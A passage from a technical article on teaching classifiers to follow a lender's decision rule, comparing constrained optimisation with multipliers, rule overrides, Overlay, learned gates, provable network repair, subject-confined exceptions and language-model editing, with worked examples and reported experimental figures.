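*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) proves a guarantee for this method, but it applies to a randomised classifier, which picks one of several trained models at random for each case. The earlier example with four groups of rejected applicants shows why randomising can help. Suppose the lender requires 85 percent agreement. If both losses are averages as defined above, the third group's prediction changes when the multiplier passes 0.2. Just below 0.2, the model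 agrees with the rule on 80 of the 100 covered applicants and gets 804 of the other 900 right. Just above it, the model agrees on 90 and gets 786 right. With a dual step of 2, the multiplier rises by 0.10 when agreement is 80 percent and falls by 0.10 when it is 90 percent, so it never settles. Using each model for a random half of the applicants meets the target on average and gets 795 right outside coverage, compared with 786 for the best single model that meets the target.

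Their Theorem 2 assumes that both kinds of update do nearly as well over the whole of training as they could have. Under that assumption, the randomised classifier nearly satisfies the true constraints on average, and its loss is nearly as low as that of the best model satisfying the stricter proxy constraints. It needs at most one more model than there are constraints, so a lender with one rule would need at most two.

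The convergence proofs require either convex losses or an almost perfect optimiser, while the experiments use ordinary gradient descent. A lender may find it hard to defend randomly giving identical applicants different decisions. Cotter and colleagues therefore also tested single models, which have no such guarantee but often did about as well.

One experiment resembles the lender's problem. A classifier decides which search results to show, using 70,874 training examples with unreliable labels and 1,814 with careful expert labels. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 35.4 percent on the unreliable test data and about 36 percent on the expert examples. Requiring an error rate of at most 33 percent on the expert examples produced a single model that met the limit, with an error rate of 35.3 percent on the unreliable data. Agreement with the experts therefore improved without raising the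 error rate on the unreliable data, although the evidence that the model met the limit appears to come from the same expert examples that set the constraint.

Cotter and colleagues also suggest requiring a model to follow a simple decision rule on a large set of unlabelled cases, which is very close to the loan problem, but they didn't test this. They did test limits on spillover, by requiring a new filter for search results to keep at least 95 percent of the old filter's correct decisions in each of ten regions. Without the limit, the new filter's error rate was 27.6 percent, but it lost about 37 percent of the old filter's correct decisions in the worst region. With the limit, the worst loss was about 6 percent and the error rate was 32.4 percent, still better than the old filter's 39.7 percent. A lender could similarly limit how many predictions change outside coverage and maximise agreement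 within that limit.

### Limits met in training and broken on new data

A model that only just meets a limit on its training data will often exceed it on new cases, because training fitted it to those records. In another experiment, Cotter and colleagues trained a network to recognise when two listings describe the same business. The main requirement was to find at least 95 percent of the true matches in each of 16 countries.

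| Training | Training error | Worst violation in training | Test error | Worst violation in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 12.2% | 17.3 points | 15.2% | 23.6 points |
| Proxy in both updates | 24.1% | 0 | 25.4% | 2.8 points |
| Proxy in the model update only | 17.5% | 0 | 19.8% | 9.0 points |

Using the true count for the multipliers lowered the error rate considerably but left less margin for new data. Some countries had few examples, and the researchers found that small sets generalise worst, which is also a problem for a rule that covers few applicants.

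A companion paper proposes a remedy. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, fit the model on one set of records and update the multipliers on another. A network may have millions of parameters that can adapt to its training data, but only a few multipliers adapt to the second set. Their Theorem 1 bounds the gap between the violation on the second set and the violation on new data, with probability $1 - \delta$, by

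$$B\sqrt{\frac{m \ln(10\tilde{B}/\epsilon) + \ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the second set, $m$ the number of constraints, $B$ the range of the constraint losses, $\tilde{B}$ the largest value of the losses used to train the model, and $\epsilon$ the precision of the optimisation. The complexity of the model doesn't appear. With one rule, $B = 1$, $\tilde{B} = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 95 percent confidence, the bound is 25 percentage points for 100 covered applicants and 2.5 for 10,000. It is therefore of little use for a rare rule, though the actual gap may be much smaller.

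The table compares test results with and without the second set, averaged over 100 runs. A negative violation means the model did better than the limit required.

| Dataset | Error, one set | Worst violation, one set | Error, two sets | Worst violation, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 17.3% | 2.2 points | 19.9% | −0.8 points |
| Business listings | 22.2% | 7.3 points | 22.1% | 7.2 points |
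| Income | 15.6% | 1.1 points | 16.9% | 0.5 points |
| Reoffending | 35.3% | 3.8 points | 37.8% | 0.4 points |

The second set reduced violations on three of the four datasets but raised the error rate by 1.3 to 2.6 points, partly because it left only half of the records for fitting the model. The lender may be able to avoid much of this increase. Its multiplier update needs only rule labels, so the second set can be made up of recent covered applications whose outcomes are still unknown.

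Individual cases can break the rule even when a limit on the average holds. *Optimization Learning* (2025) reports that training with multipliers reduces violations, sometimes substantially, but that regression models trained this way almost always violate constraints on new cases. A lender that requires 95 percent agreement can accept some exceptions, but a lender that must apply the rule to everybody can't rely on multipliers.

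### What the theory guarantees

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, ask whether adding requirements makes a problem fundamentally harder to learn from data. Their framework allows a separate distribution of inputs for each requirement, which suits rules with different coverage. Theorem 1 states that, with bounded losses, any class of models that can learn without constraints can also learn with them. The number of examples needed from each distribution grows in proportion to

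$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the model class, $\epsilon$ is now the permitted error and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many examples. For a rule that covers 1 percent of applicants, the lender has to collect 100 applications for each covered one.

This theorem assumes that someone can solve the constrained problem on the training data, which is difficult for a neural network. Theorem 2 therefore considers the Lagrangian version. It proves that this version nearly satisfies the constraints on new data, and that its loss exceeds the best possible by a sampling error plus

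$$\epsilon_0 = (1 + \|\lambda\|_1)\,M\nu,$$

where $\|\lambda\|_1$ is the total of the multipliers, $M$ limits how fast the losses can change, and $\nu$ measures how closely the network can approximate the functions in a larger, convex class. Strict requirements have large multipliers, so they make the limitations of an inflexible model more costly. The theorem also needs convex losses and a model that meets every limit with room to spare.

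Theorem 3 proves that alternating updates come close to the optimal value if each model update nearly minimises the Lagrangian. In their experiments, Chamon and Ribeiro updated the multipliers after each pass through the data, which the theorem doesn't cover, but the method still worked well. When they reversed the person's gender in the test cases, an ordinary network for predicting income changed its prediction in about 8 percent of cases, while the constrained network did so in less than 1 percent.

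That experiment gave every training example its own limit and multiplier. The multipliers were largest where the requirement conflicted most with the data. These examples were disproportionately people who were non-white, married or born outside the US. A lender could use individual multipliers to find the covered applicants for whom the loan rule is hardest to learn.

Later work clarifies how far these guarantees extend. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows that in the non-convex case, at least one model that minimises the Lagrangian comes close to satisfying the constraints at near-optimal cost, but other minimisers may not, and training could find one of those. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) adds that one can't generally expect the Lagrangian and constrained problems to have the same optimal value on a finite dataset with a non-convex model. *Primal--Dual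 Alternating Neural Learning for Timely Classification with Performance Guarantees* (2026) proves that the two values are equal for an idealised classifier that must reach a given sensitivity within a given monitoring cost.

The augmented Lagrangian that solved the cosine example also has a learning guarantee. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the solution is nearly optimal and exceeds each limit by no more than the sampling error for that constraint.

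### Requirements that no model can meet

This assumes that some model can meet the limits. The lender might have one rule that approves 100 applicants and another that rejects 100, with 20 people covered by both. Every model breaks one of the two rules for each of those 20 applicants, so the two disagreement rates add up to at least 0.20. If both limits are 0.05, the violations total at least 0.10. With a dual step of 2, the sum of the multipliers then rises by at least 0.20 at every update. Eventually the rules outweigh the loss outside coverage almost completely, and the model can become much worse there without ever meeting the limits.

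Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means its constraint can't be met. If the cause is conflicting rules, they need one of the repairs described at the start, such as removing the overlap. If the model is too simple, like the one that could only set a minimum age, a more flexible one may meet the same limits.

If neither remedy is available, training can relax the limits itself. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes a method, called resilient constrained learning, that Hounie and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds a slack $u_r \ge 0$ to each limit and charges for it:

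$$\min_{\theta,\,u}\; L_{\text{out}}(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_r u_r^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_r(\theta) \le \epsilon_r + u_r.$$

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $u_r$ to zero gives $u_r = \lambda_r/\beta$, so a rule gets more slack as its multiplier grows. If the two conflicting rules share the contested applicants equally, each needs a slack of at least 0.05. With $\beta = 40$, a multiplier of 2 provides that slack and can stop growing. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes how training relaxes a limit until the next small relaxation would raise the slack penalty by as much as it lowers the objective.

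The lender still has to choose $\beta$. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which gives each example its own constraint when fine-tuning language models, finds that varying $\beta$ controls the trade-off between the objective and compliance. $\beta$ resembles a penalty weight in this respect, but the original limit remains explicit, and the slack measures how far training departed from it.

### When a preference is enough

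Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. A marketing policy is probably a soft preference, unlike a legal duty, which is a requirement. The lender may also have no good reason to ask for 95 percent agreement instead of 90.

That choice can lead to many extra errors. In the example with four groups, raising the requirement from 90 to 95 percent means a single model must also approve the fourth group, which adds 4.8 errors for each extra decision that follows the rule. If one such decision is worth only three errors, a penalty set to that value would keep agreement at 90 percent, while a 95 percent constraint would require approving the fourth group however many errors that added.

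## Overrides, patches and other local edits

The lender may not need to teach the model the rule at all. It can put a short program around the classifier that checks the clause first. If a rule covers the applicant, the program returns the rule label. Otherwise it returns the model's prediction:

$$M'(x) = \begin{cases} c_r & \text{if } x \text{ satisfies } s_r \text{ for some rule } r, \\ M(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

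If the rules are deterministic and don't conflict, this plain override always agrees with them and never changes a prediction outside coverage. Both facts follow from the definition, so the lender doesn't need labelled test data to establish them and only has to check that the program implements the clause correctly. In the earlier example with 1,000 applications, the override compares with edits A and B as follows.

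| Model | Agreement | Accuracy outside coverage | Score with coverage weights | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 95% | 87% | 0.878 | 0.91 |
| Edit B | 70% | 90% | 0.880 | 0.80 |
| Plain override | 100% | 90% | 0.910 | 0.95 |

The override dominates both edits, and it would dominate any other edit unless that edit improved the model's accuracy outside coverage. It avoids the trade-off because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A lender therefore needs a reason to change the parameters instead of using an override.

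### What an override costs

One reason is that the model learns nothing from the rule. The model still rejects the 28-year-old with a doctorate, as well as a 28-year-old whose degree is recorded as "MSc" if the clause matches only "Master's". The model's probabilities don't change either. It may still give a covered applicant a 20 percent chance of deserving approval while the override approves them, so a lender that uses that probability to set interest rates needs to estimate it another way.

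Decisions can also change abruptly at the edge of coverage. Suppose two applicants, aged 26 and 27, differ only in age, and the model gives both a 20 percent chance. The override approves the older applicant, while the younger one stays rejected. The lender may accept this because the policy's age cutoff is there. A retrained model would usually reduce the jump by also raising the younger applicant's probability, and some lenders would welcome that spillover.

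The list of rules also grows. Alkan and colleagues warn that even one expert could produce many rules, and that a model surrounded by patches may become too complex to maintain. The number of pairs of rules that might conflict rises from 190 with 20 rules to 19,900 with 200.

Daly and colleagues raise a different objection, that an override may apply a rule more broadly than intended. The plain override approves the 28-year-old with a Master's degree, an income of 62,000 and four missed payments. That is correct if the policy is to approve everyone who meets the three conditions. But the lender may only have meant that being under 30 should no longer count against a well-paid graduate, in which case the missed payments are still a good reason to reject. The override applies whether the model rejected the applicant because of their age or for another reason.

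### Overlay changes the input and asks again

Daly and colleagues built Overlay, a system in which the user edits a rule that explains the model's predictions, so the system can store the old clause (for example, age > 30), the new clause (age > 26) and a transformation that links the two.

When a 28-year-old graduate applies and the model rejects the application, Overlay finds that the applicant meets the new clause but not the old one. It changes the age to 31, just past the old limit, keeps everything else the same and reruns the model. In the soft version, Overlay returns the result of this second run. If the model approves the applicant at 31, age was the obstacle, and Overlay approves the application. If the model still rejects the applicant because of the missed payments, the rejection stands. In the hard version, Overlay returns the rule label regardless of the second result.

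Soft Overlay therefore doesn't guarantee agreement. If the model approves 36 of the 40 rejected applicants once their age is changed to 31, agreement rises from 60 to 96 of the 100 covered applicants. The lender has to decide whether the other four are failures to follow the policy or sensible exceptions to it. Soft Overlay also assumes that the explanation describes the model's boundary accurately. If the model only starts approving such graduates at 33, changing the age to 31 won't change its decisions.

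Daly and colleagues tested both versions on four public datasets with simulated users, whose corrections came from rules learned on the full data. Soft Overlay improved on the underlying logistic regression between retrainings, and it usually beat hard Overlay. The exception was a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, where simple rules determine the outcome. In another experiment, they trained the model on only 2 percent of the data and never retrained it. Active learning, which retrained after every ten new labels, soon overtook soft Overlay, but hard Overlay quickly overtook active learning. Soft Overlay relies on a second prediction from the model, which isn't useful when the model has learned very little. Daly and colleagues suggest treating a widening gap between the two versions as a signal to retrain.

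These experiments simulate missing knowledge more than a change of policy, because the rules came from the same labels used in testing. The accuracy figures also combine covered and uncovered cases.

### Why hard Overlay damaged predictions outside coverage

Alkan and colleagues later compared FROTE, their method based on synthetic examples, with both versions of Overlay, and reported the two measures separately. In each of 50 runs, they gave every method the same three rules and used half of the records covered by the rules and half of the rest for training. The table shows the average changes for two of the three model types.

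| Dataset and model | Agreement: soft | Agreement: hard | Agreement: FROTE | F1 outside: soft | F1 outside: hard | F1 outside: FROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | +0.008 | +0.021 | +0.080 | −0.012 | −0.313 | −0.014 |
| Breast cancer, random forest | +0.005 | +0.071 | +0.097 | 0.000 | −0.299 | −0.002 |
| Mushroom, logistic regression | +0.046 | +0.202 | +0.049 | −0.001 | −0.168 | −0.000 |
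| Mushroom, random forest | +0.021 | +0.205 | +0.040 | 0.000 | −0.166 | 0.000 |

On the breast cancer data, hard Overlay lowered the F1 score by between 0.27 and 0.31 across the three models, while FROTE lowered it by at most 0.014. With LightGBM, hard Overlay lowered the score by 0.272 and FROTE by 0.001.

The hard Overlay tested in this experiment wasn't a plain override, although Alkan and colleagues describe it as using the rule's prediction for every applicable case. A plain override can't lower the F1 score outside coverage. It also always reaches 100 percent agreement, so no method can gain more, yet FROTE gained more than hard Overlay on the breast cancer data. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the claim that an override causes no spillover.

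The algorithm Daly and colleagues published suggests an explanation. It treats a stored correction as relevant to any input that meets the old clause or the new one. If an input meets only the old clause, the algorithm switches the target to the other class, and hard Overlay returns that class. Such an input lies outside the new rule's coverage, so the test compares the returned class with the input's historical label.

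Lowering the age limit from 30 to 26 does no damage of this kind, because everyone over 30 is also over 26. Raising it from 30 to 35 would make hard Overlay reject every well-paid graduate aged 31 to 35. Reversing a comparison affects far more people. Suppose the old clause covers 300 applicants, the model approves all of them, and 270 deserve approval. If a user reverses the comparison so that the new rule covers none of the 300, hard Overlay rejects them all, which makes 270 correct predictions wrong and corrects 30 mistakes. In the example with 900 applicants outside coverage, accuracy there would fall from 90 to 63 percent.

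Alkan and colleagues reversed a comparison in every rule they tested, so many inputs could meet the old clause but not the new one. The switch could also explain the small gains in agreement, because an input that one new rule covers may meet another rule's old clause and receive the wrong class from it.

This explanation is an inference from the two papers, neither of which states it. Alkan and colleagues attribute the loss to rules that differ too much from the model. That fits the inference, because a larger difference usually leaves more inputs under the old clause alone. Rerunning the comparison without the switch would show whether the explanation is right. Until then, the result is good evidence against using hard Overlay with heavily altered rules, but not against a plain override.

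The lender can avoid the problem by stating what should happen to people who no longer meet the clause. If it raises the age limit to 35 and wants to reject graduates aged 31 to 35, it can write a second rule that rejects them. The rules then cover those applicants, and the agreement figure includes them.

### Letting a learned gate decline the rule

An override applies a bad rule as faithfully as a good one. Koebler, Thon and Buettner (2025), in *MoRE-LLM*, add a small network, called a gate, that decides how much to trust the rule for each covered input. If $f(x)$ is the model's class probabilities, $r(x)$ the rule's class and $g_1$ and $g_2$ the gate's weights, which add up to 1, the prediction is

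$$\hat{y} = g_1(x)\,f(x) + g_2(x)\,r(x).$$

If the model gives an applicant a 20 percent chance of approval, the rule label is "approve" and the gate gives the rule a weight of 0.7, the combined probability is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 76 percent. Where no rule applies, the output is the model's own prediction. Training maximizes the rules' weight while keeping the total loss within 10 percent of the original model's.

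Koebler and colleagues designed the gate for rules that a language model has revised and may have got wrong. It tests each rule against the training labels, which makes sense when the labels are more reliable than the rules. Our lender's new policy is more reliable than its old labels, which reject graduates aged 27 to 30. A gate trained on those labels would learn to ignore the policy for the people it is meant to help. The method also continues to train the model itself, so unlike a plain override, it doesn't rule out spillover.

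### Repairing the network

Research on network repair starts from a trained neural network that gets certain inputs wrong, and changes the network so that it gets them right. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, judge a repair by three measures:

- Efficacy is the share of the inputs used for the repair that the repaired network classifies correctly.
- Generalisation is the gain in accuracy on similar inputs that the repair didn't use.
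- Drawdown is the loss of accuracy on dissimilar inputs.

For a rule, efficacy corresponds to the model's agreement with the rule on the covered cases used for the edit, and generalisation corresponds to the gain in agreement on new covered cases. Drawdown corresponds to the fall in accuracy outside coverage, so lower is better.

Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, are hard to repair because their weights determine both which units are active and what the active ones compute. A small change to a weight can switch units on or off, so its effect on the output is hard to predict.

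Sotoudeh and Thakur make two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and determines which units are active. The other computes the output, and the repair changes only this copy. For any fixed input, the output then depends linearly on changes to a single layer.

In their small example, a network outputs −0.5 for an input of 0.5 and −1 for an input of 1.5. The repair must bring the first output between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. If $\Delta_2$, $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$ are changes to three weights, the new outputs are

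$$-0.5 - 0.5\,\Delta_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -1 - 1.5\,\Delta_2 + 1.5\,\Delta_3 + \Delta_4.$$

Meeting the first requirement means keeping $\Delta_2$ between 0.6 and 1. Setting it to 0.6 lowers the second output to −1.9, and raising $\Delta_3$ by about 1.13 brings that output back to −0.2. No other solution has a smaller total change. For real networks, a linear program finds the smallest change to the chosen layer that works or proves that none can work.

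The guarantee of full efficacy applies only to the inputs included in the repair. A second algorithm covers regions of infinitely many inputs, which is closer to what a rule needs, but in the experiments it handled only one- or two-dimensional regions. The loan rule lets every feature outside its clause vary, so the region it covers would usually have far more dimensions.

In one experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur started with a network that classified ordinary photographs with 93.6 percent accuracy but got only 18.6 percent of 752 unusually difficult ones right. They repaired it so that it classified all 752 correctly.

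| Method | Efficacy | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, best layer | 100% | 5.3 points |
| Fine-tuning, two settings | 100% | 13.4 and 15.4 points |
| Cautious fine-tuning of one layer, two settings | 19.4% and 18.2% | −0.4 points |

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the repair images. The cautious version penalises large changes and stops early, so it did no damage but repaired almost nothing. With smaller repair sets of 100 to 400 images, provable repair had a drawdown of 1.1 to 5.1 points, compared with 8.2 to 13.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. The provable repair figures are slightly optimistic because they are for the layer that had the lowest drawdown on about 500 test images.

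A second experiment, on handwritten digits obscured by artificial fog, shows that a guarantee on the repaired inputs doesn't always lead to the best generalisation. Each repair covered every amount of fog between a clear image and a foggy one, while fine-tuning used only sampled points.

| Images used | Method | Generalisation | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provable repair, second layer | 30.7 points | 1.3 points |
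| 10 | Fine-tuning, better setting | 27.5 points | 8.3 points |
| 100 | Provable repair, second layer | 42.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | Fine-tuning, better setting | 60.0 points | 3.2 points |

With few examples, provable repair was better on both measures. With 100 examples, fine-tuning gained 17 more points than repair on new foggy images and lost less than one more point on clear ones. Many users would prefer that result. But fine-tuning's results depended heavily on its settings. With a higher learning rate, its drawdown at 100 images was 31.4 points.

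### Patches that stay where they are put

The smallest change to a classifier's weights that alters a chosen answer can also change many other predictions. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) gives an example from an earlier method, which looked for the smallest change to a digit classifier's output layer that would alter its answers to a set of specially planted images. Altering one answer lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 96.8 to 87.5 percent, and altering 25 lowered it to 6.7 percent.

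REASSURE leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network whose output is zero almost everywhere outside the region being repaired. It relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides its inputs into regions with flat sides and computes a linear function in each. For a region $A$ where the output is wrong, REASSURE finds the smallest linear correction $p_A(x)$ that fixes the output throughout the region.

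For example, suppose a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 should never output more than 2. In one region it computes $3x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is 2.6 when both inputs are 0.9. Adding the correction $-\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ lowers this to 1.7 and keeps the output at or below 2 even when both inputs are 1.

A second component, the support network $g_A(x)$, confines the correction to the region. It equals 1 inside $A$ and falls to 0 just outside it. With $\sigma$ for the ReLU function and $K$ for an upper limit on the size of the correction, the patch is

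$$h_A(x) = \sigma\big(p_A(x) + K g_A(x) - K\big) - \sigma\big(-p_A(x) + K g_A(x) - K\big).$$

Inside the region, $K g_A(x)$ cancels $K$ and the patch equals $p_A(x)$. Where $g_A(x)$ is 0, both terms and the patch are 0. A parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly the support falls. For example, if the region is the interval from 2 to 3, the correction is 1 and $\gamma$ is 10, the patch is 1 at 2.0, 0.5 at 1.95 and 0 below 1.9. The output is therefore continuous, unlike that of a plain override, but it can still be very steep.

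For a large enough $\gamma$, the locality theorem guarantees that the repair leaves the output exactly the same in every region that doesn't touch $A$, and that any neighbouring region that met the stated requirement before the repair still meets it afterwards.

This protects less than the lender might assume. The second part preserves the stated requirement, but the loan rule sets no requirement for applicants outside its coverage, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their predictions stay the same in the narrow strip next to $A$. $A$ is also a region of the network, and its boundaries may not match the clause. A region that contains a 28-year-old graduate may also contain a similar 25-year-old, and the patch would then change both predictions. The construction seems to need only a flat-sided area in which the network is linear, so the lender could probably split each region at age 26,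 but Fu and Li didn't test this.

The number of patches could also become a problem, because each one adds parameters. In an experiment on a simplified three-input aircraft collision-avoidance network, one requirement failed in 87 regions. Patching them all took roughly 5,700 new parameters, about 66 per patch, while the original network had about 3,000. All 87 repairs succeeded, and accuracy fell only from 97.9 to 97.8 percent. With Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, accuracy after repair was 85.6 percent.

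A very local repair can have almost no effect on new cases. Fu and Li repaired up to 100 errors that a digit classifier made on its test set, and measured accuracy on that same set.

| Errors repaired | REASSURE | Sotoudeh and Thakur's method | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 96.7% | 67.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 96.1% | 81.9% |

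The standard test set has 10,000 images, so 100 repaired images account for the whole rise from 98.0 to 99.0 percent. REASSURE caused no visible damage, but these figures give no evidence that it corrected any images beyond the ones it was given. A rule is better suited to local repair than a list of mistakes, because its clause defines which inputs the change should apply to.

For large networks, Fu and Li attach the patch to a late layer, which keeps it small but gives up the locality guarantee for the original inputs. After 50 of these repairs to an image classifier, accuracy on other photographs fell from 83.1 to 81.3 percent. It fell to 68.9 percent with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method and to 66.9 percent with fine-tuning.

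### Exceptions confined to one subject

O'Hare (2026), in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, confines edits differently, in a setting where several organisations share a published rule, such as a limit on the voltage that electronic parts may carry in a spacecraft. Each organisation has private test records showing that the rule is too lenient for some of the parts it uses, and none wants to share those records.

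The method first writes the published rule exactly into a small network. An organisation can then change the network only by declaring an exception, which specifies the subject (such as one manufacturer), the scope, the kind of limit and its size. A program searches the 127 possible declarations, including "no change", using the organisation's own records. It proposes a change only if the change corrects more records than it breaks and the improvement is unlikely to come from noisy labels alone. A neutral body then calculates the weight change from the declaration and writes it into a unit reserved for that subject.

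That unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\ell(x) - G(1 - x_k) - G(1 - \text{scope}(x))\big),$$

where $\ell(x)$ is 1 or more if the item breaks the new limit, $x_k$ is 1 for items from subject $k$ and 0 for others, and $\text{scope}(x)$ is 1 inside the declared scope and 0 outside it. $G$ is at least as large as $\ell(x)$ can get. If $\ell(x)$ is 2 and $G$ is 8, the unit outputs 2 for an in-scope item from the right manufacturer, and the network subtracts this from its score and rejects the item. For the same item from another manufacturer, the sum is −6, so the unit outputs 0 and nothing changes. Resetting the unit to its original weights withdraws the exception exactly.

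On synthetic data with 30 records per organisation, the method got 96.6 percent of decisions right, compared with 91.7 percent for the unchanged rule. It beat seven other learning methods by 2.5 to 4.1 percentage points, and it never changed a decision about another organisation's items. But O'Hare drew the true exceptions from the same list of declarations that the program searched, so they always took a form that the program was set up to find.

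Confining an edit to one subject limits who it can harm, but doesn't make it correct. The paper reports its method's failures at length. When one exception applied to all three organisations, boosted trees trained on everyone's records did 2.4 points better than the paper's method, which learns from each organisation's records separately. With ten records, the method proposed a change in only 22.3 percent of cases. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, 17.8 percent of its proposals were worse than the published rule. When O'Hare shuffled the outcomes to remove any real pattern from the records, the method still proposed changes in 76 percent of cases, although the plan had set a limit of 10 percent.

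The method also couldn't express our lender's policy. The policy lowers an age limit, which makes the rule more lenient, but declarations can only make it stricter. When the true exceptions were more lenient than the rule, the program proposed nothing and its accuracy was the same as the rule's, 93.5 percent.

O'Hare concedes that when the network contains only the published rule, a table of exceptions beside the rule would make the same decisions. The table, a plain override with a column for the owner, would also be easier to read, and deleting a row would withdraw an exception.

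The case for the method is only slightly stronger with a trained network. Adding typed exceptions to the network made it 5.4 points more accurate than it was alone, and 3.1 points more accurate than the published rule with the same kind of exceptions. But a table beside the trained network would again make the same decisions. The main advantage of writing the exceptions into the weights is practical, because one procedure can check, identify and withdraw everything in a single file.

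### Editing language models

Researchers also score edits to language models separately on efficacy, generalisation and locality. An edit usually changes one fact. Efficacy is whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question, generalisation is whether it does so when the question is reworded, and locality is whether its answers to other questions stay the same. An edit that succeeds on the first two but changes too many other answers is an over-edit.

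O'Hare sorts the main methods by where they store the change. ROME writes a fact into one layer with a rank-one update, the simplest change to a weight matrix. MEMIT and AlphaEdit extend this approach to many facts and protect existing ones. GRACE stores its edits in a removable codebook outside the weights, which makes it more like an override.

A rank-one update spreads to other questions in much the same way as the training step described earlier spread to other applicants. Let $W$ be the layer's weights, $k_*$ the layer's input for the edited question and $v_*$ the output that would produce the new answer. The update is

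$$W' = W + (v_* - W k_*)\,u^\top, \qquad u \cdot k_* = 1.$$

The edited question now gets the output $v_*$. Any other question, with layer input $k$, receives the same change multiplied by $u \cdot k$. For example, if $k_*$ is (1, 1) and $u$ is (0.5, 0.5), a question with layer input (1, 0.5) receives 75 percent of the change, and one with (1, −1) receives none.

The editor can protect the first question, at (1, 0.5), by choosing $u = (-1, 2)$, which still satisfies $u \cdot k_* = 1$ but gives that question a multiplier of zero. However, the question at (1, −1) then receives three times the intended change, in the opposite direction. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so there is much more room to protect other questions, but the editor has to know which ones they are.

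A rule is harder to write this way than a fact. One such update can edit a rule exactly only if $u \cdot k$ is 1 for every covered input and 0 for every other. Suppose a rule has two conditions and the layer's input is $k = (1, a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 if their condition holds and 0 otherwise. When neither holds, $u \cdot k$ must be 0, so the first entry of $u$ is 0. When only one holds, $u \cdot k$ must also be 0, so the other two entries are 0. But then $u \cdot k$ is 0 instead of 1 when both hold. The edit can therefore be exact only if an earlier layer already detects the combination. O'Hare's reserved units avoid this limit because the ReLU function lets them respond only when several conditions hold together.

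Changing a rule in the prompt avoids editing weights, but the model may not follow the change. This happened with some rules in the policy-editing test described earlier.

O'Hare's experiments with language models show that a small test can miss a wrong rule. Two models wrote weight edits directly, and both left out the same term of the published rule. Their edits fitted every record the organisation had but made 1,575 errors among its 124,416 possible items. A stronger model received the rule and the records in its prompt and made the decisions itself. It got 347 of 360 test items right, compared with 348 for the edited network. When given the same input twice, it made the same decisions on the test items but stated two rules that disagreed on 450 possible items.

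## When the rule itself is wrong

If a rule is mistaken, an edit that raises model-rule agreement can make the model wrong more often.

### Policies and beliefs

The loan rule can be a policy or a prediction, depending on what the label records. If the label records the lender's decision, approving well-paid graduates over 26 is correct because that is the lender's policy. If the label records whether the borrower repays, the rule is a prediction that these graduates will repay, and it will be wrong for some of them.

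Alkan and colleagues assume that new cases differ from the training data because a policy has changed or because the training data were never representative. When the data are unrepresentative, the expert supplies a belief about cases missing from the records, and that belief may be false.

Suppose a factual rule covers 100 applicants and gives 80 of them the right label. If there are only two classes, a model's accuracy on these applicants depends on which of them it labels differently from the rule.

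| Model | Agrees with the rule | Correct on covered applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the rule | 100 | 80 |
| Departs on 10 applicants, all of whom the rule gets wrong | 90 | 90 |
| Departs on 10 applicants at random | 90 | 74 on average |
| Departs on exactly the 20 whom the rule gets wrong | 80 | 100 |

A model that always follows the rule can't be more than 80 percent accurate. Two of the models agree with the rule equally often, but their accuracy differs by 16 percentage points.

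A rule that is right on 80 of the 100 cases it covers may still be worth teaching. If the unedited model gets 70 of those cases right, following the rule on all of them gains ten correct predictions. If the model gets 88 right, following the rule loses eight. Agreement with the rule rises either way, so the lender can't use it to tell whether accuracy on those cases rose or fell.

### Softening a mistaken rule

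Alkan and colleagues ran an experiment in which the expert was wrong. In each run they gave FROTE one rule, kept every covered record out of training, and left the test labels unchanged. They still call the result model-rule agreement, but here it is accuracy on the covered test cases, measured against their original labels.

They expressed doubt about the rule by making it probabilistic. Each synthetic example received the rule's class with probability $p$. Otherwise it received its base record's label, or a random other class if that label was already the rule's class. The table gives average changes over 50 runs with logistic regression, plus or minus one standard deviation.

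| Probability $p$ | Mushroom: accuracy inside coverage | Mushroom: combined score | Wine: accuracy inside coverage | Wine: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.206 ± 0.344 | +0.007 | +0.416 ± 0.305 | −0.011 |
| 0.6 | +0.242 ± 0.386 | +0.009 | +0.448 ± 0.317 | −0.010 |
| 0.8 | +0.249 ± 0.390 | +0.009 | +0.423 ± 0.348 | −0.011 |
| 1.0 | +0.173 ± 0.296 | +0.006 | +0.338 ± 0.327 | −0.008 |

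On both datasets, full confidence in the rule gave the smallest gain inside coverage. On a third dataset, breast cancer, every gain was between 0.005 and 0.007, so the probability made almost no difference.

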